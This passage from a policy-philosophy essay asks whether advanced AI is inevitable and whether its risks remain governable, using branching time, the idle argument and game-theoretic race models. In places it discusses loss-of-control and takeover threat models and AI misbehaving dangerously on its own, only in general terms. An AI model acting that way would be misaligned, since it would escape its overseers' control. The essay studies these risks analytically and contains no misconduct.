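The most capable AI is already an inflexible technology by Collingridge's four signs. Developers train it in very large data centres, which are expensive, take a long time to build, and depend on specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Owners who have paid for these data centres will want to keep them in use. A new hedging circle could also form if companies build data centres to meet forecast demand and then add AI to more products to use the capacity.

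These investments don't all commit companies to building more powerful models, though. A data centre can run existing models for customers, or do other computing, instead of training a more powerful one. Chips become outdated within several years, so companies have to keep deciding whether to buy more. Revenue from existing models gives companies a strong reason to keep selling them, but it also helps to pay for their successors. Some commitments are harder to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy.

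Dependence on AI has grown quickly, at least among the companies that make it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. These companies could still go back to programming by hand, but this will get harder if their programmers lose practice or leave. AI companies adopt their own products unusually early, so their experience is better evidence of where other firms may be heading than of how dependent those firms are now.

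Whether it is too late therefore depends partly on what counts as the same technology. Croy complained that Collingridge never explained how to tell when a technology is new. This matters for AI because chatbots and coding tools are well on the way to being entrenched, but nobody depends on superintelligence yet, as Lovely said of AGI. People who treat them as a single technology will think the time for refusing has passed, but others can reply that superintelligence is a separate, more dangerous technology that is still at the stage when refusing it is easiest.

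The second group has the better argument, but by less than it may seem. The same companies, chips and researchers would produce both technologies, and investors may already be counting on profits from the later one. But withholding a future model is much easier than withdrawing one that millions of people use, and some developers have voluntarily delayed or restricted a release.

### The timing of AI law

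Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain why he has changed his mind about regulation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or misbehave dangerously on its own, but the company was less sure what form these risks would take or how to test for them. He thought a detailed law would probably create pointless work and miss the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws, including California's SB 53 in 2025, that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents.

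He now thinks the risks have arrived, and cites the threat to cybersecurity from Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. He wants binding rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

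Amodei's account supports Croy at least as much as Collingridge. He knew the general kinds of danger years in advance, but not the details, and he could not persuade most policymakers and companies to take them seriously while AI still looked like another consumer app. A disclosure law was a sensible response by Collingridge's standard, because it is cheap, easy to amend and likely to bring evidence to light. But it did little to stop AI from becoming more entrenched while people waited for that evidence.

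The delay could be harmful by Amodei's own estimates. He thinks powerful AI is likely if the trend continues for another year or two, and that Congress can take several years to act. If *K* is 2026 and *L* is three years, binding rules would arrive in 2029, after the systems he most wants them to cover. He worries that policymakers' early steps are at least a year behind. Governments can sometimes act faster when they are frightened, but they would have been better prepared if they had drafted binding rules in 2024, to take effect if the dangers he already expected appeared.

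The European Union legislated early. Its AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI into risk categories, and *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises it for presuming that people can define and contain risk in advance. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had not yet begun to apply. Collingridge might have approved of correcting a law while it was still easy to do so. But in the meantime employers, banks and schools can go on installing the systems those duties were meant to cover, and each installation makes a later change harder.

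## Whether the two claims can both be true

The two claims can both be true if people can lose the power to refuse a technology while they still have the power to regulate it. But people who make both claims often use a different idea of what is possible for each, which is easier to notice with exact definitions.

Philosophers can model this question with *branching time*, an idea Saul Kripke suggested to the philosopher Arthur Prior in a 1958 letter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) explains, it represents the world as a tree. The past is a single trunk, and the branches are the reachable futures, meaning the courses that events could still take. Something is inevitable if it happens in every reachable future, so the inevitability claim about AI is that somebody builds it in all of them. The governability claim is that the risk stays at an acceptable level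 in at least one reachable future, and that people can choose to bring that future about.

The two claims are compatible. Someone who can't prevent winter can still fix a leaking roof before it comes. Similarly, both claims are true if AI arrives in every reachable future and people can choose at least one of those futures in which its risks stay low.

A safe future is "reachable" only if some path leads to it. The lack of a proof that safe superintelligence is impossible does not show that such a path exists. People must also be able to choose the safe future. If safeguards depend on a researcher happening to find the right idea, a safe future may be reachable, but no government can choose it.

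The definition of inevitability is strict too. A prediction that AI will arrive in 2030 can be correct even if that arrival isn't inevitable, because the prediction is only about the path people will actually take. Amodei suggests that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. His claim covers every path from 1947 onward, including any in which a nuclear war ended research in 1962. Bostrom avoids this difficulty by making his conjecture conditional on continued research.

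### Four futures

Suppose only four futures are possible. AI arrives early or late, with or without adequate safeguards, and does serious harm only in the two futures without them. AI arrives in all four, so the inevitability claim is true. If people can choose whether to have safeguards, the governability claim is also true.

Two further assumptions are that safeguards take so long to develop that they can't be ready if AI arrives early, and that competition between developers rules out any delay.

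| Future | Serious harm? | Still reachable if safeguards need time? | Still reachable if competition rules out delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with safeguards | No | No | Yes |
| Early, without safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late, with safeguards | No | Yes | No |
| Late, without safeguards | Yes | Yes | No |

If both assumptions hold, the only future left is the one in which AI arrives early without safeguards. The inevitability claim is then still true, because AI arrives in that future, but the governability claim is false.

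People lose the option of safe AI only if safeguards need time and developers can't wait. If safeguards need time but developers can wait, people can still choose to have AI late and safe, and if developers can't wait but safeguards are quick, they can have it early and safe. Amodei's hope that export controls will give interpretability enough time depends on at least one of the two assumptions being false.

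The example also shows that the reasons for one claim can undermine the other even though the claims are consistent. When some possible futures are ruled out, a statement about every future stays true as long as at least one remains, but a statement that there is a future of a certain kind may become false. So an argument that makes AI look harder to stop by ruling out futures can never help the governability claim, and may refute it. A treaty that made delay possible would instead restore the late, safe future without making AI any less inevitable.

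Real choices are seldom this clear-cut, and most people who call a risk governable mean more than that one good outcome exists. Suppose safeguards have a 20 per cent chance of being ready if AI arrives early and a 90 per cent chance if it arrives late. If *e* is the probability that AI arrives early, the probability of harm is 0.8*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*), or 0.1 + 0.7*e*. A policy that cut *e* from 90 to 50 per cent would cut the probability of harm from 73 to 45 per cent. That would be a large reduction, but few people would call the remaining risk acceptable. Even a policy that ruled out early arrival would leave a 10 per cent chance of harm, and reducing it further would require better safeguards.

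### The idle argument

If the arrival of AI is already settled, doing anything about it can seem pointless. Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing at all. Cicero's *De Fato* (trans. H. Rackham, 1942) gives the example of a patient deciding whether to call a doctor. According to the argument, fate has already settled whether the patient will recover, and that outcome will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero adds that the argument can be made without the word "fate", by supposing instead that "you will recover" has been true from all eternity.

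The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, writing in the third century BC, answered the Idle Argument, which holds that calling a doctor is pointless if fate has already settled whether the patient will recover. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If Socrates is going to die on a certain day whatever he does, that is a simple fact. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Nor does it make sense to say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called events connected in this way co-fated ("condestinate" in Rackham's translation). The patient's recovery and the doctor's visit may also be co-fated, because the visit may cause the recovery.

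This reply separates fatalism from determinism. Fatalism here is the view that an outcome, such as the death of Socrates, will happen whatever anyone does. (Philosophers often use the word for a different view, that nobody can do anything except what they actually do.) Determinism is the view that earlier causes fix the outcome, but those causes can include what people do. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said, "Fatalism is determinism with you left out." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism accepts the reply as exactly right, but adds that it isn't clear where the argument it answers goes wrong in a generalised version that leaves out fate.

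Nobody can sensibly be a fatalist about the arrival of AI, because AI needs engineers, chips and money, just as Milo needs an opponent to wrestle. But if one opponent withdraws, another may take his place. The reasonable form of the inevitability claim is that AI developers may be replaceable in the same way. AI could then arrive even if any single company stopped developing it, but not if they all stopped.

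Chrysippus's reply helps people who want to stop AI as much as people who want to govern it. Even if the future is settled, what people do may be part of what brings it about. AI may turn out well because it was regulated, and it may come because nobody campaigned against it. People who hold the combined view accept this reply when it defends regulation but often overlook that it also defends campaigning. They may have good evidence that campaigning would fail, but that evidence has to be about companies and governments, not simply that the future is settled.

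The idle argument has a modern version. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes Michael Rothschild, who thought capitalism was inevitable and called it a waste of energy to be for or against a natural phenomenon. This is doubtful even about nature, since malaria is a natural phenomenon and people who opposed it drained swamps to reduce it.

### From "some AI" to "this AI, now"

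The American Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, which the same article studies, contain a common mistake about what is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", because anyone could read the published algorithms and send the software anywhere in the world. This is a good reason to think that nobody can recall existing AI. Other witnesses described future AI as unstoppable too, and Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause development were not feasible. That may be true, but Dally's argument doesn't show it, because people can't copy a model that nobody has trained yet.

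People can make the same slip by moving from "eventually" to "soon". In the example with four futures, AI arrives in all of them, but early in only two. More generally, "AI arrives at some date in every future" does not imply "there is one date by which AI has arrived in every future". AI might arrive in 2028 in one future, in 2060 in another and in 2300 in a third. Its arrival would then be inevitable, but not by 2030, or even by 2200.

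A speaker can easily move between the two without noticing. The claim that matters to a legislature is that companies will build the most powerful general systems within a few years, regardless of the law. That claim needs its own evidence, such as how many developers have the necessary chips and how easily they could move abroad.

### Whose choices count as fixed

People also tend to treat their rivals' choices as fixed and their own as free. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents a logic that helps to show when this is a mistake. It treats the interacting parts of a computer system as players in a game. A group of players can force an outcome if it has a strategy that works whatever the other players do. A group of all the players can force any outcome that happens in some reachable future, while a group with no players can force only outcomes that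 happen in every reachable future and so are inevitable. Most questions about what people can control concern groups between these two extremes.

One of their examples has two processes, each controlling one switch. A process can leave its switch off or turn it on, but once on, the switch stays on. Suppose the processes are two companies, and turning on a switch means building AI. Neither company can guarantee a world without AI, because the other may build it, so each can truthfully say "I can't stop it." But if both leave their switches off, AI never arrives, so it would be false for them to say "we can't stop it."

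Treating a rival's choice as fixed is often sensible for a company deciding what to do, particularly if nothing it does will change the rival's mind. But the company is wrong to present its conclusion as a fact about the world when the rival is saying the same thing about the company. Alur and colleagues would call stopping AI in this example a "collaborative possibility", which all the players can achieve together, as opposed to an "adversarial possibility", which one group can achieve whatever the others do.

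Governing the risk may require as much cooperation as stopping AI would. If a catastrophe follows when any one developer leaves out a safeguard, then every developer has to adopt it. Someone who says that rivals would never agree to stop, but assumes they will all adopt the safeguard, is treating the rivals' behavior as fixed in one case but changeable in the other. Some safeguards don't need everyone's cooperation. For instance, a country can make itself safer by repairing its own software, even if its rivals are careless.

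### Where the line falls

*Selective determinism* means treating some parts of the future as fixed and others as open. This is not wrong in principle. Engineers treat gravity as fixed and the design of a bridge as open. But they can explain the difference, and they don't change what they count as fixed to save money.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds determinism among people who disagree about nearly everything else about AI. The investor Marc Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory, but according to the article he thinks prosperity can come only from new technology and free markets. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the social harms of AI, insists that present institutions and funding inherently steer AI towards reinforcing existing hierarchies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that unless governments act together to pause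 or halt AI development, humanity will lose control and may be wiped out.

The article calls MIRI's argument fatalistic, which is a little unfair. A patient who believes she will die unless she sees a doctor is not a fatalist. MIRI's position is nearly the reverse of the combined view: it treats whether advanced AI is built as open, and the consequences of building it soon as more or less fixed. Since the two views differ on what is open and what is fixed, at least one of them needs a better justification.

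One possible line between what is fixed and what is open separates physical constraints from institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits determinism with drawing attention to hard constraints, such as the energy that AI systems need, but criticises it for understating how institutions and interests shape technology. Treating only the hard constraints as fixed would be a principled choice, but it wouldn't help the combined view. Rivalry between companies and between countries is a matter of institutions and interests, so it would count as open, and so would stopping AI.

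Cost could also be used to separate what policy can change from what it can't. A halt to AI development would then count as infeasible and a disclosure law as feasible. But expensive safeguards would also count as infeasible.

A more promising approach treats rules that one government can impose at home as open, and anything that requires every major power to agree as fixed. A government could then regulate a great deal, including AI that employers use to choose staff and AI in medical devices, while accepting that it can't stop AI worldwide. But any safeguard that works only if every developer adopts it would also count as fixed, and some of the most important protections against catastrophe may be safeguards like this. So the combined view is easiest to defend for risks that one country can deal with by itself.

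### When causes also fix what governments do

A determinist may say that all this gives governments too much credit. Incentives and history shape an official's decisions as much as an engineer's. If causes fix the development of AI, they fix its regulation too, and nobody really chooses either. Vallicella, in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, sets out a general form of this worry. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the distant past completely fix what I do. Neither is up to me, so things that are not up to me completely fix what I do. The ancient philosopher Carneades similarly argued that if every event had earlier causes, necessity would govern everything and nothing would be in our power. Since something plainly is in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate.

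Compatibilists, who think that determinism and free choice can both be real, reply that a choice can have causes and still be a choice. According to Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, in John C. Rolfe's 1927 translation, Chrysippus defined fate as an unalterable chain of consequences but still held that people control their plans and decisions. He compared a person to a roller, which needs a push to start but rolls because of its own shape. In the same way, an AI accident might put equal pressure on two governments, and only one might pass a good law, because only one had officials who understood the technology. But the roller did not choose its shape, and Cicero thought that Chrysippus had ended up supporting necessity against his will.

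Dennett goes further and argues that determinism makes people freer. Someone who has to cross a field in a thunderstorm is better off if lightning follows a pattern, because she can time her run. Regulators also need predictability, because a safety test is useful only if a model's behaviour in the test reliably predicts what it will do later.

His argument that a deterministic world need not be an inevitable one is less successful. He uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one fixed rule. Some patterns can destroy or dodge others that would have damaged them. He reasons that these patterns avoid harm, that whatever is avoided is avoidable, and therefore that not everything in a deterministic world is inevitable. Steward (2006) objects in *Determinism and Inevitability* that only what actually happens could be inevitable. The harms that the patterns avoid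 never happen, and nobody thought those were inevitable.

The argument is stronger if it uses a broad sense of what could have happened. The narrow sense considers only worlds exactly like ours was, so determinism leaves one possible future. The broad sense also considers slightly different worlds. In this sense, a steamship now travelling at 20 knots can do 25, even if the state of its engines and the sea makes 20 knots the only speed possible at this moment. Steward thinks this rescues only a heavily qualified version of Dennett's conclusion.

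Governing AI risk may require only that a different law would change the risk. When people ask whether a government can reduce the risk from AI, they usually want to know what would happen if it passed a different law, not whether it could pass that law with every particle in the universe exactly where it is. It can be true that the law would reduce the risk even if earlier causes explain why the government did or didn't act.

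But anyone who defends the governability claim in this way has to judge the inevitability claim by the same standard. In the narrow sense, determinism would make AI inevitable only in the way that it makes every other event inevitable. In the broad sense, AI is inevitable only if it would still arrive if the people involved decided differently, so whether it is inevitable depends largely on how many of them we suppose decide differently. The simultaneous discoveries Heilbroner cites suggest that the loss of almost any one inventor would not prevent AI. They do not show what would happen if every major government changed its policy at once, which some plans for governing AI would require.

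## Whether the competition that drives development also defeats governance

Rivalry between companies and between countries is the best reason to think that AI will arrive whatever any one of them decides. It may also be the best reason to doubt that they will make the sacrifices that safety requires. Cremer and Kemp raised a similar objection when they asked why carefully steering AI development should be easier than banning it.

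### How competition can make history look determined

In 2015 Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, military–economic adaptationism, that could make technological determinism true without technology having any mysterious force of its own. The mechanism resembles natural selection. Societies use different technologies and organise people around them in different ways. Some of these arrangements make a society richer or better at fighting. Societies that have them grow, conquer their neighbours, or frighten their neighbours into adopting the same arrangements. Eventually most of the world lives with the arrangements that competition favours, even if few people wanted them. Meiji Japan's adoption of Western technology fits this pattern well.

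Dafoe treats competition through war or trade as one case of a more general theory, in which something always selects among technologies. Pinch and Bijker's bicycle is another case, since cyclists and the public selected among its designs. Dafoe therefore thinks determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions, the most important of which is the scale at which they look.

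Determinism fits long periods better than short ones because small differences in growth compound. If one way of running an economy grows 2 percentage points a year faster than another, two countries that start level will differ by only about 10 per cent after five years, but after a century one will be about seven times as large as the other. A government can therefore ignore competitive pressure for a few years without falling far behind, but probably not for a hundred. Determinism also fits the world better than it fits a single country, because one country can choose to refuse a profitable technology without much effect on the worldwide trend. The mechanism also depends on strong competition, since a country with no dangerous neighbours can keep an inefficient arrangement for much longer.

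This is much stronger support for the claim that somebody will eventually build advanced AI than for the claim that they will build it by 2030. That is a problem for the combined view, because governance has to last as long as the danger does. A costly safety rule may survive competition for five years but erode over fifty, as countries with looser rules pull ahead.

However, competition doesn't always work against safety. Airlines whose planes crash lose passengers, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can also change the outcome. But these pressures work best when accidents are frequent and people can tell who caused them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The incentive is weaker still when catastrophes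 are rare. A developer whose carelessness creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a decade without one. Its rivals would see ten years of faster growth and no accidents, and would probably copy it. If a catastrophe then hit everybody, the careful developers would have gained nothing from their caution.

### A race in which the winner's precautions matter

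*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how much safety competitors give up. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum of *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

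A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/*en*. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/*en*, or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

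More teams and more enmity therefore increase the danger. A higher *µ* reduces it, because skill then matters more than risk-taking, and a team gains less by cutting safety.

Knowledge can increase the danger too. When teams know their own capability, weak teams take risks to catch up. When they know every team's capability, the leading team cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

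| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The model also has exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took desperate risks. When capability matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

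The model assumes that somebody builds AI, so it cannot show that development is inevitable. But it shows that the combined view can hold under competition. AI is built in every cell of the table, while the chance of disaster ranges from 0 to 67 per cent, and governments could influence some of the factors behind that variation. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. If every team merged, there would be no rival to give the merged team a reason to skimp on safety or to force it to build AI at all.

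Enmity between countries may be hard to reduce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable, which is roughly what a high value of *e* means.

### How many developers have to comply

In the race model, the outcome depends on one team's precautions, but other dangers depend on every developer's actions, so small chances of failure add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten developers act independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of building a dangerous kind of AI. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If each also has a 90 per cent chance of complying with a safety rule, the chance that all ten comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

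With many independent developers, someone will almost certainly build the AI and someone will probably break the rule, even though each is unlikely for any given developer. The large number of developers therefore supports the claim that the AI is inevitable but undermines the claim that its risks can be governed.

The 35 per cent figure is too low if a developer who does not build the AI can do no harm by ignoring the rule. If building the AI and breaking the rule are unrelated, each developer then has a 3 per cent chance of doing both, and the chance that none of the ten does both is 74 per cent. If only the leader's compliance matters, the chance of safety is 90 per cent.

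Whether the leader's compliance is enough depends on the danger. It may be enough if the first very powerful AI gives its owner a lasting advantage, or if nobody else can yet build anything as dangerous. It is not enough if the danger is AI helping someone make a biological weapon, because an attacker can choose the most careless developer whose model is good enough. Compliance that is enough at first can also stop being enough as other developers catch up. A careful leader then gains time for everyone, but somebody has to use that time to build defences or get the followers to be careful too.

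If a single violation would defeat a safety rule, developers must comply with it as reliably as they would with a ban. For a 90 per cent chance that none of the ten developers builds the AI, each must refrain with a probability of about 99 per cent. If all ten build it, each must follow the safety rule with the same probability for a 90 per cent chance that they all comply. The safety rule may still be easier to achieve, because it usually requires a developer to give up much less. But its supporters can't dismiss a ban merely because one violation would defeat it.

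Real developers aren't independent, either. They buy chips from the same suppliers, and several may answer to the same government. If one law had a 90 per cent chance of making all ten comply together, that figure would replace the 35 per cent calculated for independent developers. If the law banned building the AI, it could also raise the chance that nobody builds it well above the 3 per cent in the illustration.

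### What a developer gives up by slowing down

A developer loses much more by holding back alone than by holding back together with all the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI companies during the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company would destroy the value of all three. In the main scenario, each company uses half its computing power to make its models more capable. The period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the duration and the probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not offer them as estimates.

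If the companies had to follow a common rule, set only to maximise their combined payoff, they would cut that research to 0.06 per cent of their computing power. The period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. A company that slows down alone loses some of its chance of commercial leadership and counts only a third of the danger it removes, because its rivals would have borne the rest. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes about 33 times as much danger as the companies would require if they decided jointly.

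The size of this gap is partly an assumption, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that the model would reproduce companies spending half their computing power on research. But the result doesn't depend on altruism. Without the common rule the companies still race, even though they would be better off under it by their own standards.

In this model, competition between the companies weakens a rule that covers only safety research but does not defeat it. In the main scenario, the companies spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety research and 50 per cent on capability research. If a government made them spend 25 per cent on safety, they would raise capability research to 75 per cent, taking the computing power from services for customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 per cent.

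The common rule on speed reduces the danger far more, but it is so strict that it resembles a ban. The companies reach the end of the period only because their computing power doubles every six months in the model. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent. At least with these numbers, steering AI development fairly safely requires nearly as much restraint as stopping it.

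### When selfish companies slow down

Two AI companies that care only about profit might slow down without government intervention. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a model in which knowledge about safety improves steadily, at a fraction *g* of the full speed of AI development. If the leading company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

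An example with invented numbers and a constant risk illustrates the result. Suppose that developing AI at full speed adds 12 percentage points to a company's annual profit growth, and that a rival doing the same takes away 4. If both race, their profits grow by 8 per cent a year. If safety improves at half of full speed and both slow down to match it, their profits grow by 4 per cent a year and there is no risk. Slowing down together therefore lowers each company's growth by 4 points. If only one slows down, it loses 6 points, half of its own 12, while its rival keeps racing.

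These two figures separate three outcomes. If racing carries a risk of disaster below 4 per cent a year, the companies race. Between 4 and 6 per cent, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 6 per cent, only the safe pace is stable, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

In the middle range, both companies would prefer the safe pace, and each races only because it expects the other to race. Telling them that nobody can slow AI down could help make that true. A credible agreement could change their expectations and therefore their behavior, even if neither cares more about the public than before.

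When the yearly risk of disaster is below 4 per cent, the two companies earn more by racing together than by slowing down together, because they count only their own profits. Competition therefore isn't really the obstacle to slowing down. They would still race at a yearly risk of 3 per cent, which means about a 45 per cent chance of disaster over twenty years. Neither company wants an agreement, so a government that cares about everybody else's losses would have to impose the safe pace.

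Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can see its rival's new models only after a delay, the rival can break an agreement and build a lead before anyone responds. When the risk is moderate, companies can keep to the safe pace only if this delay is short enough.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to gamble. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any time, so they can respond if a rival cheats. An inspector would therefore do best to report whether each company is keeping the agreement, and be more careful about revealing exactly how close it is to the next breakthrough.

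### Which measures would also permit a ban

Safeguards are most likely to survive competition when they cost companies little. Suppose inspectors catch half of those who break a rule. If skipping a safety test gains a company $100 million, a fine of more than $200 million makes skipping it unprofitable on average. If breaking a ban on advanced AI would gain the company $100 billion, the fine would have to exceed $200 billion, which hardly any company could pay. The temptation to break a ban also grows as more companies obey it, because a lone violator would have the market to itself. A government could therefore enforce the safety test but fail to enforce the ban, as the combined view requires.

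People can also make safeguards cheaper. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that competing companies work together on safety research, so that none bears the whole cost of work that benefits them all. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that small government nudges could have a large effect, for example by helping competitors share incident reports. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) objects that even completely successful safety research would leave the pressure to be first. That is true, but the pressure would do much less harm if a safe system were as cheap and quick to build as a dangerous one. Nobody knows whether safety will ever be that cheap for the most powerful AI.

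Controlling scarce inputs such as chips doesn't require persuading every developer. But a system that could hold every developer below a certain amount of computing power could also set the limit low enough to prevent anyone from building a more powerful model. Someone who relies on such a system to slow AI down can still argue that a ban would be unwise, but not that it would be unenforceable while the system lasts.

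The system might not last, though. Amodei expects chip controls to work for only a few years, and researchers can find ways to do more with fewer chips. The controls might therefore support a long pause but not a permanent ban. A ban also differs politically from export controls, which restrain a rival, because it would require the countries that control the chips to restrain themselves.

Agreements to steer AI development are as hard to verify as agreements to ban it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that developers can write software covertly and conceal training, and that nobody can reliably detect a system's capabilities without access to it. If so, a treaty on safety tests and a treaty against building AI would both fail.

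A ban could even be easier to check than a requirement to run safety tests. An inspector may be able to tell that a large data centre is switched off, but to find out whether a working one is running honest safety tests, she needs access to systems that its owner regards as valuable secrets. However, few governments would switch off data centres that serve millions of people. A more realistic ban would stop the training of new models but allow the use of existing ones, and telling the two apart also requires some access.

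The main advantage of steering is therefore that it requires giving up less growth. In the example of the two companies, keeping to half speed was stable once the risk reached 4 per cent a year. If safety hardly improved, keeping pace with it would amount to a halt, and the companies would give up nearly all of their 8 per cent growth. The risk would have to reach about 8 per cent a year before they could sustain that halt. At risks between these two levels, selfish rivals could sustain a slowdown in AI development but not a halt.

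In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping temporarily is part of the same strategy as keeping to the safe pace. Companies that have got slightly ahead of safety stop completely until it catches up, but they don't stop if they are already too far ahead, because waiting would take too long. An agreement strong enough to keep AI at a safe pace would therefore sometimes have to enforce a pause, and it would work best if it started early.

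### Reactions that the models leave out

These models contain developers but no voters, unions or protesters. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises a similar omission in two accounts of how people might gradually lose influence to AI, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues. He says both describe feedback that makes the danger worse, such as one failing institution weakening another, but no negative feedback to slow it down. He thinks it implausible that people would lose their jobs and their say in public decisions without organising against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules about AI.

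Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before anyone builds such an AI, and might prevent anyone from building it. Van de Poel worried that claims of inevitability are self-fulfilling. On Jedlička's account, such claims could also frighten people into preventing the predicted outcome.

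Some of this criticism also applies to models of races, although he does not direct it at them. The companies in Gan's model never face a government that changes the rules after a near miss, and a developer that expected such a government might behave more carefully from the start. A strong enough public reaction would also change what competition rewards, because a reckless company does not gain from its speed if elected representatives will take away its licence.

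Negative feedback does not guarantee good governance, however. Jedlička grants that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. People whose jobs depend on AI may organise to defend it. He also expects reactions to differ between the United States, Europe and China, so a backlash could stop developers in one country while their rivals elsewhere continue to race.

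The reaction might also come too late. Gan's scenario assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, when AI is improving fastest. Anyone who waited for clear signs of harm would have very little time to organise a protest, let alone pass a law.

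## What the history of other technologies shows about inevitability and restraint

Models of competition can show why rivals might race or hold back, but not how often people have done either. For historical evidence, determinists point to inventions that several people made at about the same time, while their critics point to technologies that people could have had but chose to do without.

### Inventions with several inventors

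Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office with his own. The legal dispute that followed cost millions of dollars. Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), says such near-simultaneous inventions are common and gives the light bulb as another example, which Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented in 1880.

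In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries, dating from 1420 to 1901, that two or more people had made independently. They compiled it from biographies, letters and notebooks. Kelly (2010) quotes their examples of the steamboat, with five claimants, and the electric railway, with six. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor.

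The sociologist Robert Merton proposed in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people would make them independently, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for example, left behind many discoveries that nobody knew about, and other scientists made them again. Lemley reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies found that two or more teams had invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. He thinks many of the exceptions came from accidents or experimental errors.

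These lists are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. But like the case studies of bicycles and boilers, they leave out what people never built, so they are much weaker evidence about whether a feasible invention will appear at all.

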